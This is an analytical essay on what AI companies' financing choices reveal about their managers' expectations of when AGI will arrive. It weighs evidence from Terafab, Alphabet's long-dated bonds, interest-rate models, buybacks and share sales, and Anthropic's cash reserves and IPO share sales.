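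Most of Terafab's planned output would go to Tesla's robots and self-driving cars and to data centres in space. Little of it could help xAI build AGI by 2029, and Musk's companies are still buying chips from TSMC, Samsung and Micron. Terafab therefore isn't evidence of a race to AGI by that date. Someone who expected steady scaling and very large robot sales could want the same factory.

The project is better evidence of what Musk expects to happen after AGI. If he thought AGI would arrive in 2028 and quickly replace today's ways of making chips, or that profits would soon stop mattering, a factory due to reach full size in 2032 would be a poor investment. He seems to expect chips to stay scarce. He may also be hedging against rapid changes in chip design, since Terafab aims to cut the development cycle for a new chip to a few weeks, from six to nine months.

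Binding orders would be much stronger evidence. If Terafab signed non-cancellable contracts in 2027 to buy EUV machines for delivery in 2031, an observer could reasonably conclude that Musk expected today's manufacturing methods to remain valuable in the 2030s. But the contracts would be about as consistent with him expecting AGI in 2028 as in 2038.

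## Long or short debt, at fixed or floating rates

The largest cloud companies used to pay for nearly all their data centres out of profits. In 2025 they sold about $120 billion of bonds, up from an average of about $28 billion a year from 2020 to 2024, according to Chicago Booth's *Money turning into pixels* (2026). They passed the 2025 total in the first half of 2026.

A company that borrows chooses how long to borrow for and whether to pay a fixed rate or a floating one, which moves with market rates. If AGI would raise interest rates, a company that foresaw AGI before its lenders did should borrow for decades at a fixed rate. Economists disagree about whether AGI would raise rates.

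### Why AGI might raise interest rates

The *real interest rate* is what a loan pays after inflation. Three economists, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, argue that the prospect of very powerful AI should raise it whether the AI turns out well or badly. People who expect to be far richer in ten years have little reason to save, and people who expect to be dead have none. In both cases there is less money to lend, so borrowers have to pay more for it. In the simplest version of their model,

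real interest rate = impatience + yearly extinction risk + growth / willingness to shift consumption

Impatience is how much people prefer spending now to spending next year. The willingness to shift consumption is how readily they will move spending between years for a reward. If impatience is 1%, the willingness is 1 and nobody fears extinction, economic growth of 2% a year gives a real interest rate of 3%, and growth of 30% a year gives 31%. A 5% yearly risk of extinction would add about five percentage points to either rate.

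Chow and colleagues also estimated how much uncertain forecasts of transformative AI should affect the real interest rate on 30-year loans. A 45% chance of such AI by 2043 would raise the rate by about three percentage points, and a 50% chance within five years would raise it by 13 points. The actual American rate was only 1.6% at the end of 2022. They concluded that either transformative AI was a long way off or lenders were making a very expensive mistake. They wrote that anyone who believed lenders were mistaken should consider borrowing immediately to lock in the low rate.

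### What the borrower stands to gain

Take a company that sells a 30-year bond at a fixed 5.5%. Three years later, new loans of that kind cost 8.5%. The bond still pays $5.50 a year on each $100 for another 27 years and then returns the $100. An investor who can earn 8.5% elsewhere will pay only

5.5 × (1 − 1.085^(−27)) / 0.085 + 100 × 1.085^(−27) ≈ $69

The first part is the value of the remaining interest and the second is the value of the final repayment. The original lender has lost $31, and the company has gained the same amount because it could buy back its debt for $69 or keep paying 5.5% while its rivals pay 8.5%.

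The next table gives the value after three years of $100 borrowed at a fixed 5.5% for different terms.

| Original term | Rates rise to 8.5% | Rates rise to 6% | Rates fall to 3.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $100 | $100 | $100 |
| 10 years | $85 | $97 | $112 |
| 30 years | $69 | $93 | $135 |
| 100 years | $65 | $92 | $155 |

A 30-year bond gives the borrower about twice the gain of a 10-year bond if rates jump. A 100-year bond adds only another $4 to that gain, and the borrower loses much more if rates fall. The value of a floating-rate loan would stay close to $100 in every column because its interest would move with the market.

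Locking in a rate for decades costs money. In February 2026 Alphabet paid 3.7% on three-year notes and 5.65% on 30-year notes, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Alphabet in $20 Billion USD-Denominated Bonds Offering* (2026). Over the first three years, the 30-year notes cost about $6 more per $100 borrowed. If long-term rates then rose by three percentage points, the gain from having locked in the lower rate would be about $30. If rates can only make that rise or stay where they are, the 30-year notes are the better choice when the chance of the rise is above roughly 20%.

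A manager who gives AGI by 2029 a 60% chance, and is sure it would raise interest rates by three points, should borrow long, while one who gives it 10% should borrow short, at least if interest is all that matters. But if the first manager thinks there is only a one-in-three chance that AGI would raise rates that much, the overall chance of that rise falls to 20% and the choice hardly matters.

A manager could also expect debts to stop mattering after 2029, because of a catastrophe or because money has lost its importance. This manager would count only the payments due before then. Alphabet's three-year notes would cost $111 per $100 borrowed, including the repayment. Its five-year notes, at 4.1%, would cost $12 and its 30-year notes $17, so the manager would have no reason to choose the 30-year notes over the five-year ones.

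### How far rates might actually move

Wachter and Wachter extended their model of AI investment to interest rates and found a much smaller effect. If people are moderately averse to risk, the risk-free rate rises by about half a percentage point, even when AI comes to make up the whole economy. Faster growth pushes the rate up, but people also save more because the future is so uncertain, which pushes it down. At Alphabet's February rates, a half-point rise would leave a company that had borrowed for 30 years better off by less than $1 per $100 borrowed.

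The estimate is for an economy with a 4% annual chance of another jump in AI productivity. Someone who thinks AGI will probably arrive within three years has reason to expect a larger rise. Wachter and Wachter also say their method understates the full effect.

*Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), the academic version of Chow and colleagues' argument, includes the same precautionary saving. When the willingness to shift consumption is 1, uncertainty lowers the real rate by half the variance of growth. If expected growth rose from 2% to 5% but came with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, the two effects would roughly cancel. Rates also needn't rise if people care only about keeping up with others, or if AI keeps inventing goods that make future spending as attractive as spending today.

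*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) provides some direct evidence from American government bonds. It covers 30 model releases by Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI from November 2022 to December 2025. Yields fell around these releases, by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. If investors expected AI to raise rates, yields should have risen when a model was better than expected. The falls were concentrated around releases after which forecasters on Metaculus moved their AGI dates earlier.

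In the simplest model, the average release would mean that investors had lowered either their forecast of yearly consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points or their estimate of the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 percentage points. The growth explanation is hard to accept because, if the effects lasted, 30 releases would have taken about 1.5 percentage points off expected growth during an AI boom.

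Andrews and Farboodi discuss other explanations that fit better with optimism about AI. The gains may go to wealthy people who save much of their income, or faster growth may make government debt safer. Wachter and Wachter think safer debt could reduce any rise in American government yields by 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points. The bond manager PIMCO attributes about half of the fall around releases to a lower *term premium*, the extra return lenders want for tying up their money for a long time.

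Whether a model is open or closed seems to matter too. Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) found that yields fell after releases of closed models but rose after releases of models that anyone can download, so investors weren't just reacting to a shorter wait for AGI.

Theory can produce almost any answer. In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, Maresca (2025) finds that one-year interest rates could reach 10% to 16% before transformative AI exists, compared with about 3% in the same model without competition for wealth. In his model, AI takes over all human work, and households receive the income from that work in proportion to the capital they own when the AI arrives. Households therefore want capital, and because bonds give them no share of this income, they will lend only at a very high rate. At 13%, a $10 billion floating-rate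 loan would cost $1 billion a year more than at 3%, in the years when a lab racing to AGI would be shortest of money.

A later paper by Maresca reaches the opposite conclusion. According to its abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), the risk-free rate falls to near zero even as growth rises from 2% to 11%. As Andrews and Farboodi explain, AI could shift wealth towards people who own risky assets, so the people who buy safe bonds would expect to have less in future and have more reason to save. If this is right, a company that expects AGI should borrow at floating rates.

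A finance chief could therefore be confident about AGI but have no idea what it would do to interest rates, and would then choose the term of a loan for other reasons.

### What Alphabet and the others borrowed

Alphabet has sold bonds in several currencies, and their terms are public. Cleary Gottlieb's *Alphabet in Record Inaugural £5.5 Billion and CHF 3.055 Billion Bonds Issuances* (2026) gives the sterling terms, and its *Alphabet in €9 Billion Offering and Inaugural C$8.5 Billion Offering* (2026) gives the euro terms. Davis Polk's *Alphabet $25 billion notes offering* covers the second dollar sale.

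| Sale | First and last repayment | Fixed rates | Floating-rate part |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 billion, February 2026 | 2029 and 2066 | 3.7% to 5.75% | None |
| £5.5 billion, February 2026 | 2029 and 2126 | 4.125% to 6.125% | None |
| €9 billion, May 2026 | 2030 and after 2045 | 3.2% to 4.8% | None |
| $25 billion | 2028 and 2066 | 4.5% to 6.5% | $1.25 billion |

Each sale of dollar bonds had an average term of about 15 years, weighted by amount. Only 3% of the $45 billion carries a floating rate, and Alphabet has to repay all of that part by 2029. This appears to fit what Chow and colleagues recommended, but large companies with good credit usually sell mostly fixed-rate bonds anyway. Alphabet also sold $7 billion of notes due by 2029. A company confident that rates would rise would have avoided those, because it might have to replace them at the higher rates.

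Alphabet's £1 billion bond due in 2126 attracted the most attention. It was the first 100-year bond from a technology company since the late 1990s, according to Bloomberg's *Alphabet Plans Tech’s First 100-Year Bond Since Dot-Com Era* (2026). Alphabet pays 6.125% on it, 1.2 percentage points more than the British government was paying (Semafor's *Google goes long with 100-year bond* (2026)). The bond made up only about 4% of the nearly $32 billion that Alphabet raised in two days, and it is hardly better than a 30-year bond as a bet on rising rates.

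The other large cloud companies also borrowed for long terms. The BIS, a bank owned by the world's central banks, found that most of the bonds large cloud companies issued in 2025 had terms of more than five years. It says the companies wanted to secure funding for building projects that take several years. Amazon's free cash flow was negative in the autumn of 2026 and Meta's was close to zero in the second quarter, so neither could keep building at that pace for long without reserves or outside money.

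Oracle depends more on lenders than they do. Wachter and Wachter report that in February 2026 it announced $50 billion of financing for the following fiscal year's construction. navnoorbawa, a finance blog, reports that one $25 billion Oracle bond attracted $129 billion of orders. Investors placed these orders even though the cost of insuring Oracle's debt had jumped a few months earlier. Five years' cover cost about 0.37% of the debt a year in July 2025 and 1.51% in November, according to World Finance's *Is computing power ABS on the horizon to fund AI?*

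If lenders would recover 40% of their money after a default, those prices imply that the chance of Oracle defaulting within five years rose from about 3% to 12%. The true chance is probably lower, since the prices include a profit for the sellers of insurance. Between the dates of those prices, Oracle signed its $300 billion contract with OpenAI. Investors were evidently worried that AI revenue wouldn't arrive in time to pay for the data centres. They could have had that worry whether they expected AGI in 2028 or 2045.

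### Debt behind leased chips

An observer who looks only at a hyperscaler's bonds will miss the debt that other companies take on to supply its data centres. In a common arrangement the BIS describes, a separate company buys or develops a data centre, often with money from private lenders. The AI company leases the site, and its rent repays the debt. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) argues in *Data Centers* that such structures increase borrowing and make the risks harder to see, while protecting the hyperscalers' own credit ratings.

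Anthropic's five-year chip leases also rely heavily on borrowed money, including the loan of up to $42 billion from Broadcom.

Debt repaid from rent over five years is a poor way to bet on interest rates. A company that borrows $10 billion this way at a fixed 8% pays $2.5 billion a year and owes about $4.5 billion after three years. If rates have risen three points by then, the fixed rate is worth less than $0.2 billion to the company. In the earlier example, the gain on a 30-year bond of the same size was $3.1 billion.

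Chip lenders have their own reason to keep the term short, since the equipment may be worth little after five years. Anthropic might have preferred to borrow for 30 years at a fixed rate, but it was losing money in the third quarter of 2026 and few lenders would have offered that. The short term of its chip debt is therefore better evidence of what lenders would accept and how quickly chips lose value than of when its managers expect AGI.

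### What the lenders believe

A lender who expects AGI to raise rates should refuse to lend to Alphabet for 30 years at 5.65%. Chow and colleagues estimate that long-term rates would rise by 13 percentage points if the market came to see a 50% chance of transformative AI within five years. A 30-year bond at 5.5% would then be worth about $30 per $100 of face value. Lenders who accept such rates must doubt either that AGI is close or that it would have this effect, but the rate alone doesn't show which.

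Many investors buy very long bonds to cover long-term obligations, not to bet on rates. TechRepublic's *Alphabet Launches Rare 100-Year Bond to Fund Massive AI Push* explains that these buyers are mainly pension funds and insurers, which owe money for decades. If rates rise, a pension fund's bonds lose value, but the fund also needs less money today to cover the pensions it has promised. A fund that has matched its bonds to those pensions ends up about even, however AI affects rates.

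These lenders hardly depend on Alphabet surviving until 2126, either. The interest adds up to the purchase price after about 16 years, an analyst told Deutsche Börse. Discounted at 6.125%, the final repayment accounts for only about 26 pence of each £100 a lender pays today.

### Ordinary reasons to borrow for decades

This demand gives Alphabet a simple reason to sell very long bonds. Investors placed £30 billion of orders for its £5.5 billion of sterling debt. That was more than all the ordinary new sterling bonds that companies sold in 2025, a fund manager told City AM (*Google's 100-year bond 'plays into' AI bubble fears*). Alphabet was planning to spend about $180 billion in 2026 and needed many kinds of lender. It sold bonds in sterling, euros, Swiss francs and Canadian dollars so that it didn't have to raise all the money from American investors.

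Buildings are another reason. About 60% of Alphabet's technical infrastructure is servers and network equipment, and it expects servers to last six years. If the rest lasts 25 years, the life that Microsoft assumes for its buildings, the average is

0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 25 = 13.6 years

That is close to the 15-year average term of Alphabet's dollar bonds. Land lasts longer, so the debt looks like a reasonable match for what Alphabet is building.

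Long debt also protects a company from having to refinance at a bad moment. If Alphabet had borrowed the whole $20 billion for three years, it would have to find new lenders in early 2029, possibly during an AI slump. A company that expects steady scaling would pay something to avoid that, and so would one that expects AGI in 2028 but knows AGI might come a few years late.

Alphabet had so many ordinary reasons to borrow this way that its bonds are almost no evidence about its timelines. If 75% of managers who expect AGI soon would have done the same in Alphabet's position, and 70% of those who don't, an observer who initially saw a 30% chance that Alphabet's managers expect AGI soon should raise that to about 31%.

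### A loan that outlives its chips

Long fixed-rate borrowing would be more telling if the company spent the money on things that wear out quickly. For example, a lab that could borrow for five years at 5% might instead sell $10 billion of 30-year bonds at 6.5% and spend all the money on chips it expects to use for three years. By 2030 the chips would be out of use, but the lab would still owe the $10 billion and pay $650 million a year in interest until the 2050s.

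A lab that expected steady scaling would rarely want long-term, fixed-rate debt to buy chips, because it would need to borrow again for every new generation while still paying for the old ones. A lab that expected AGI by 2029 might accept such debt, either because it expected rates to jump or because it expected to be rich enough for the debt not to matter. Suppose 15% of labs that believe in near-term AGI would borrow this way, and 5% of labs that doubt it. Seeing a lab do so would raise an observer's estimate that it believes in near-term AGI from 30% to 56%. The figure for believers is only 15% because many would expect rates to stay flat or fall, and others couldn't find a willing lender.

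When a company is buying both chips and buildings, the money from a bond mixes with its other money, so nobody can trace it to particular chips. An observer could instead compare the average term of all the company's debt with the average life of everything it is buying. The company might also have used a *swap*, a contract that exchanges fixed interest payments for floating ones, which would remove most of the bet on rates.

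Refinancing would be easier to interpret than new borrowing, because the company wouldn't be choosing long-term debt to match the life of new buildings. If it replaced loans not due until 2028 with 30-year fixed-rate bonds at a higher rate, it would be paying extra either for protection against a slump or because it expected long-term rates to rise soon. If it also kept increasing its chip orders, fear of a slump would be the less likely reason.

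## Buybacks, dividends, share sales and cash

A company with spare cash can pay dividends, buy back shares, buy more compute or hold the cash. If it is short of cash, it can borrow or sell new shares. Managers who expect AGI soon should find some of these choices much more expensive than others.

### What each choice implies

Paying a dividend normally means managers have no better use for the cash. Dwarkesh Patel applied the same reasoning to the profit Anthropic planned for 2028. But companies are reluctant to cut a dividend once shareholders expect it, so a long-standing one may be weak evidence of what managers think today.

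A buyback also returns cash, but only to the shareholders who sell, and the others then own a larger share of the company. Managers may choose a buyback because they have run out of good projects or because they think the shares are too cheap. Someone who expects AGI by 2029, and thinks most investors don't, might well believe the shares are cheap.

Selling new shares gives the buyers part of any future gain, so managers who expect a huge gain should sell shares only when they can't raise enough money more cheaply.

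Suppose the stock market values a company at $1 trillion and the company has $10 billion to spare. Believers in near-term AGI think the company is worth $1.5 trillion, while doubters think the market is right. The table shows what each use of the $10 billion is worth to shareholders who keep their shares.

| Use of the $10 billion | Believers' estimate | Doubters' estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Dividend | $10 billion | $10 billion |
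| Buyback | $15 billion | $10 billion |
| Compute available now | $20 billion | $12 billion |
| Cash kept for a year, then spent on compute | $16 billion | $11 billion |
| Compute paid for now but arriving in 2030 | $9 billion | $8 billion |

The buyback retires 1% of the shares. Believers value that 1% at $15 billion, so by their estimate the remaining shareholders gain $5 billion at the expense of those who sell.

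If compute is available now, both groups should buy it. If chips or power will take a year to arrive, both should keep the cash until then. If suppliers can deliver nothing before 2030, believers should buy back shares, while doubters have no reason to prefer a buyback to a dividend. A dividend is never the best choice for believers. It leaves them $5 billion to $10 billion worse off than the best option would, while doubters lose at most $2 billion.

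If the same company sold $10 billion of new shares, the buyers would own about 1% of it. Believers think that stake is worth $15 billion, but they would still gain from the sale if the money bought compute worth $20 billion to them. If they already had the cash or could borrow it, they could buy the compute without giving up the stake.

All this assumes that AGI would make the company's own shares more valuable. Managers don't have this reason to buy back shares if they expect a rival to build AGI first, or if their share price already reflects AGI. Some shareholders who expect AGI might want a dividend because, as Chow and colleagues argued, they have little reason to save.

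### Payouts at the five largest builders

*Big Tech returns smallest share of cash to shareholders in 15 years* (Murugaboopathy, 2026) compares payouts at Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle in the first nine months of 2025 and 2026. It gives growth rates and free cash flow for 2025, from which we can calculate that year's operating cash and capital expenditure.

| $ billions, January to September | 2025 | 2026 |
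|---|---|---|
| Cash from operations | About 421 | 542.9 |
| Capital expenditure | About 277 | 556.9 |
| Free cash flow | 143.5 | −14.0 |
| Buybacks | 81.8 | 13.6 |
| Dividends | 33.9 | 37.0 |
| Payouts as a share of cash from operations | 27.4% | 9.3% |

Alphabet and Meta account for nearly all of the fall in buybacks. Together they bought back $66.5 billion of shares in the first nine months of 2025 and none in 2026. Microsoft cut its buybacks in the September quarter from $5.7 billion to $4.4 billion. It still accounted for nearly all of the five companies' buybacks in 2026, so Oracle bought back very little at most. Amazon pays no dividend and has not bought back shares since 2022.

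The five companies' capital expenditure rose by about $280 billion. Higher cash from operations covered $122 billion of that, and smaller buybacks covered $68 billion. The companies had to get the other $90 billion or so by drawing on their reserves instead of adding to them, or by raising money from lenders and investors.

Any project this large would have forced similar cuts. Amazon's capital expenditure in the third quarter was $75.9 billion, while its operations brought in only $42.4 billion. A company in that position would have to borrow or use its savings to pay for a buyback, whether it was building for AGI or for waiting cloud customers. Suppose 95% of companies that believe in short timelines and 90% of those that doubt them would stop buybacks in that position. An observer who saw a 30% chance that a company was a believer should raise it only to 31% after the company stopped its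 buybacks.

Alphabet and Meta spent $66.5 billion on buybacks in 2025. At the prices Jensen Huang gives, that would have paid for another gigawatt of finished AI data centre. They may have lacked the chips or power to use the money that way, or thought their shares were cheap.

Companies also buy back shares for a more ordinary reason, to raise earnings per share. Murugaboopathy cites an estimate by the bank ING that buybacks cut Alphabet's share count by 9.5% between the end of 2020 and 2025, adding roughly 2% a year to its earnings per share. Alphabet's buybacks also fit the views of its AI chief, Demis Hassabis, who still thought in January 2026 that AGI was five to ten years away.

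### When a payout would be hard to explain

Continued payouts would be much better evidence than cuts if they came from a company that said AGI was near and could afford to act on it. Suppose a company's managers say AGI is two years away, and the company has plenty of cash left after its capital expenditure. Suppliers are offering chips and power that it could use within a year, but it raises its dividend instead of buying them.

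By the invented figures above, a believer would give up $10 billion on every $10 billion paid out, and a doubter only $2 billion. If 10% of believers and 50% of doubters would raise the dividend anyway, an observer who sees a raise should lower the chance that the managers are believers from 30% to 8%. A buyback would be weaker evidence, because some believers would think the shares were a bargain. If 30% of believers and 50% of doubters would choose one, the chance should fall only to 20%.

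A large one-off dividend is also better evidence of a company's timelines than a small regular one, which the company may keep paying only to avoid alarming its shareholders.

None of the companies discussed here clearly met all these conditions in 2026. Microsoft kept up its payouts, but Satya Nadella expects AI to take decades to transform the economy, so the payouts don't conflict with his stated views. OpenAI says AGI is near, but it has no spare cash to pay out because it is running a large cash deficit.

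### Alphabet's share sale

Alphabet went from buying its own shares in 2025 to selling new ones in 2026. On 1 June it announced that it would raise $80 billion. Mint's *Alphabet's AI Push* describes three parts:

- $10 billion from Berkshire Hathaway, the investment company that Warren Buffett built;
- $30 billion through banks, half of it in preferred shares that later convert into ordinary ones;
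- $40 billion that Alphabet would raise by gradually selling shares on the open market, probably from the third quarter.

Alphabet's total equity raise soon rose to about $84.75 billion, according to Tech Times' *Alphabet Raises $84.75 Billion To Feed Its AI Compute Hunger* (2026). In *Alphabet raises record $85B in equity for AI infrastructure*, Dina (2026) called it the largest stock offering ever.

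Alphabet had plenty of cash when it announced the sale. It held more than $126 billion in liquid assets and had reportedly raised around $85 billion of debt in the previous year, according to The Tech Portal's *Google's parent Alphabet confirms $80Bn equity raise plan for AI expansion* (2026). If its managers had thought the shares were worth one and a half times their price, they would have believed they were selling $127 billion of stock for $84.75 billion, and they should have preferred to borrow more first. Lenders were evidently still willing, because Alphabet raised another $29 billion of debt in the third quarter.

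The sale is therefore slight evidence that Alphabet's managers did not expect AGI to make the shares far more valuable within a few years. The evidence is slight because Alphabet needed so much money that even managers who expected AGI soon might have sold shares to avoid depending too heavily on lenders. Its liquid assets would have covered only about eight months of its planned 2026 capital expenditure, and its total debt had already passed $100 billion.

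Alphabet's stated reason was that customers wanted more AI services than it could supply, which fits either expectation. It also needed power, land and supplies, and its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had said in April that he worried about getting enough of them. The open-market part of the plan suits that problem because Alphabet can slow its share sales if it can't spend the money yet. It raised about $12.4 billion from share sales in the third quarter.

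### Anthropic's unspent money

Anthropic is a harder case because its chief executive expects something beyond AGI soon and the company has kept most of its cash. By 30 June 2026 it had raised $141.1 billion since its founding. It still held $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*. Together these came to $131.7 billion, equal to 93% of what it had raised.

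Google and Berkshire Hathaway were the only companies other than banks with more cash than Anthropic, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026). Anthropic earned more than $1 billion in interest in half a year, according to Muppidi and Hirsch's *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement* (2026).

A lab that thinks AGI may be two years away seems to have little reason to hold cash to earn interest. Anthropic pays Nscale and Lambda roughly $16 million a year per megawatt. At that rate, $131.7 billion would rent more than 8 gigawatts of computing capacity for a year.

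But a large part of the cash had probably arrived only weeks before the end of June, since Anthropic (2026) announced a $65 billion funding round on 28 May. Payments from customers also covered most of Anthropic's spending. Zvi notes that in the first half of the year, its operations brought in $3.9 billion more cash than they used.

The best explanation is that Anthropic needs a reserve for the contracts it has already signed. At the end of September it still had $131.9 billion, less than a third of the payments due by the end of 2030. Under the survival limit that Dario Amodei's policy implies, Anthropic can safely order one more dollar of compute for every dollar of spare cash. If it had spent $50 billion on chips in June, it would have had to sign $50 billion less in contracts or accept a greater risk of bankruptcy.

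Delivery delays are another reason. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) explains that Anthropic has to book much of its capacity years ahead, and some payments depend on how much suppliers deliver. SpaceX, for example, was not due to finish delivering its capacity until December 2026. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have also been unwilling to provide all the capacity Anthropic wants, partly because they increasingly see it as a competitor, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New Prospectus Shows Revenue Is Growing Fast* (2026).

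Delays can't fully explain why Anthropic kept so much cash, because it found $5 billion of short-term compute in the third quarter by paying higher prices, and that was less than 4% of its cash. A lab desperate for research compute might have bid for much more, though it might not have found many more chips in a shortage. If 50% of believers and 60% of doubters would have kept this much cash in Anthropic's position, an observer who saw a 30% chance that its managers are believers should lower it to 26%.

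Anthropic then raised far more. Its November listing brought in $91.6 billion, after the banks used an option to buy extra shares, and seven technology companies paid another $26 billion in a private sale, according to Nairametrics' *Anthropic IPO proceeds hit $93.5 billion as underwriters exercise extra share option* (2026). Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, puts the total after fees at about $117 billion. Some of this replaced other funding, because Google's purchase of about $10 billion of shares halved the $20 billion of further financing that Anthropic could have requested from Google.

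In exchange, Anthropic gave up about 8% of a company valued at roughly $1.5 trillion. If AGI tripled its value, that stake would be worth about $350 billion. Managers who were sure of this, and sure the company would survive until then, should have sold much less. But Amodei is unsure how quickly revenue will follow the technology, and given his beliefs, selling shares is a sensible way to prepare for a bad year. The listing also let employees sell some of their shares, which many would want to do whatever they thought about AGI.

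### The founders' share sales

Mint reports that each of Anthropic's seven founders planned to sell 3,378,378 shares at the listing, worth about $250 million at an assumed price of $74 a share. At the final price of $83, each sale came to about $280 million, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Founders Pocket $2B* (2026).

Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Founders Are Cashing Out While the Stock Tanks*, thought the founders' share sales looked bad because the price fell soon afterwards, but accepted that nobody can determine their motives. Someone who expects AGI to multiply a company's value seems to have a reason to keep every share.

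The small size of the sales makes them much weaker evidence. Amodei sold only about 1.4% of his shares, and each founder still has about 237 million shares, worth around $19 billion, according to Novaknown's *Anthropic's Founders Locked In $280 Million Each Before Trading Opened* (2026). If AGI tripled the share price, a founder would have missed about $560 million in gains by selling, while the remaining shares would have gained nearly $40 billion. Even a founder who was nearly certain of AGI might give up that $560 million to have some money that didn't depend on Anthropic.

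The founders have also pledged to give away 80% of their shares. The filing calls the pledge voluntary and revocable, according to *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026). The pledge alone doesn't explain the sales, because founders can donate shares without selling them first. But a founder who expects AGI by 2029 and wants to pay for work on its risks has a good reason to sell some shares now.

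About 180 days after the listing, the founders can sell up to 29% of their shares, worth about $5.7 billion each at $83 a share. Sales on that scale would be better evidence that they doubted the share price would rise much by 2029, unless they gave most of the money away.
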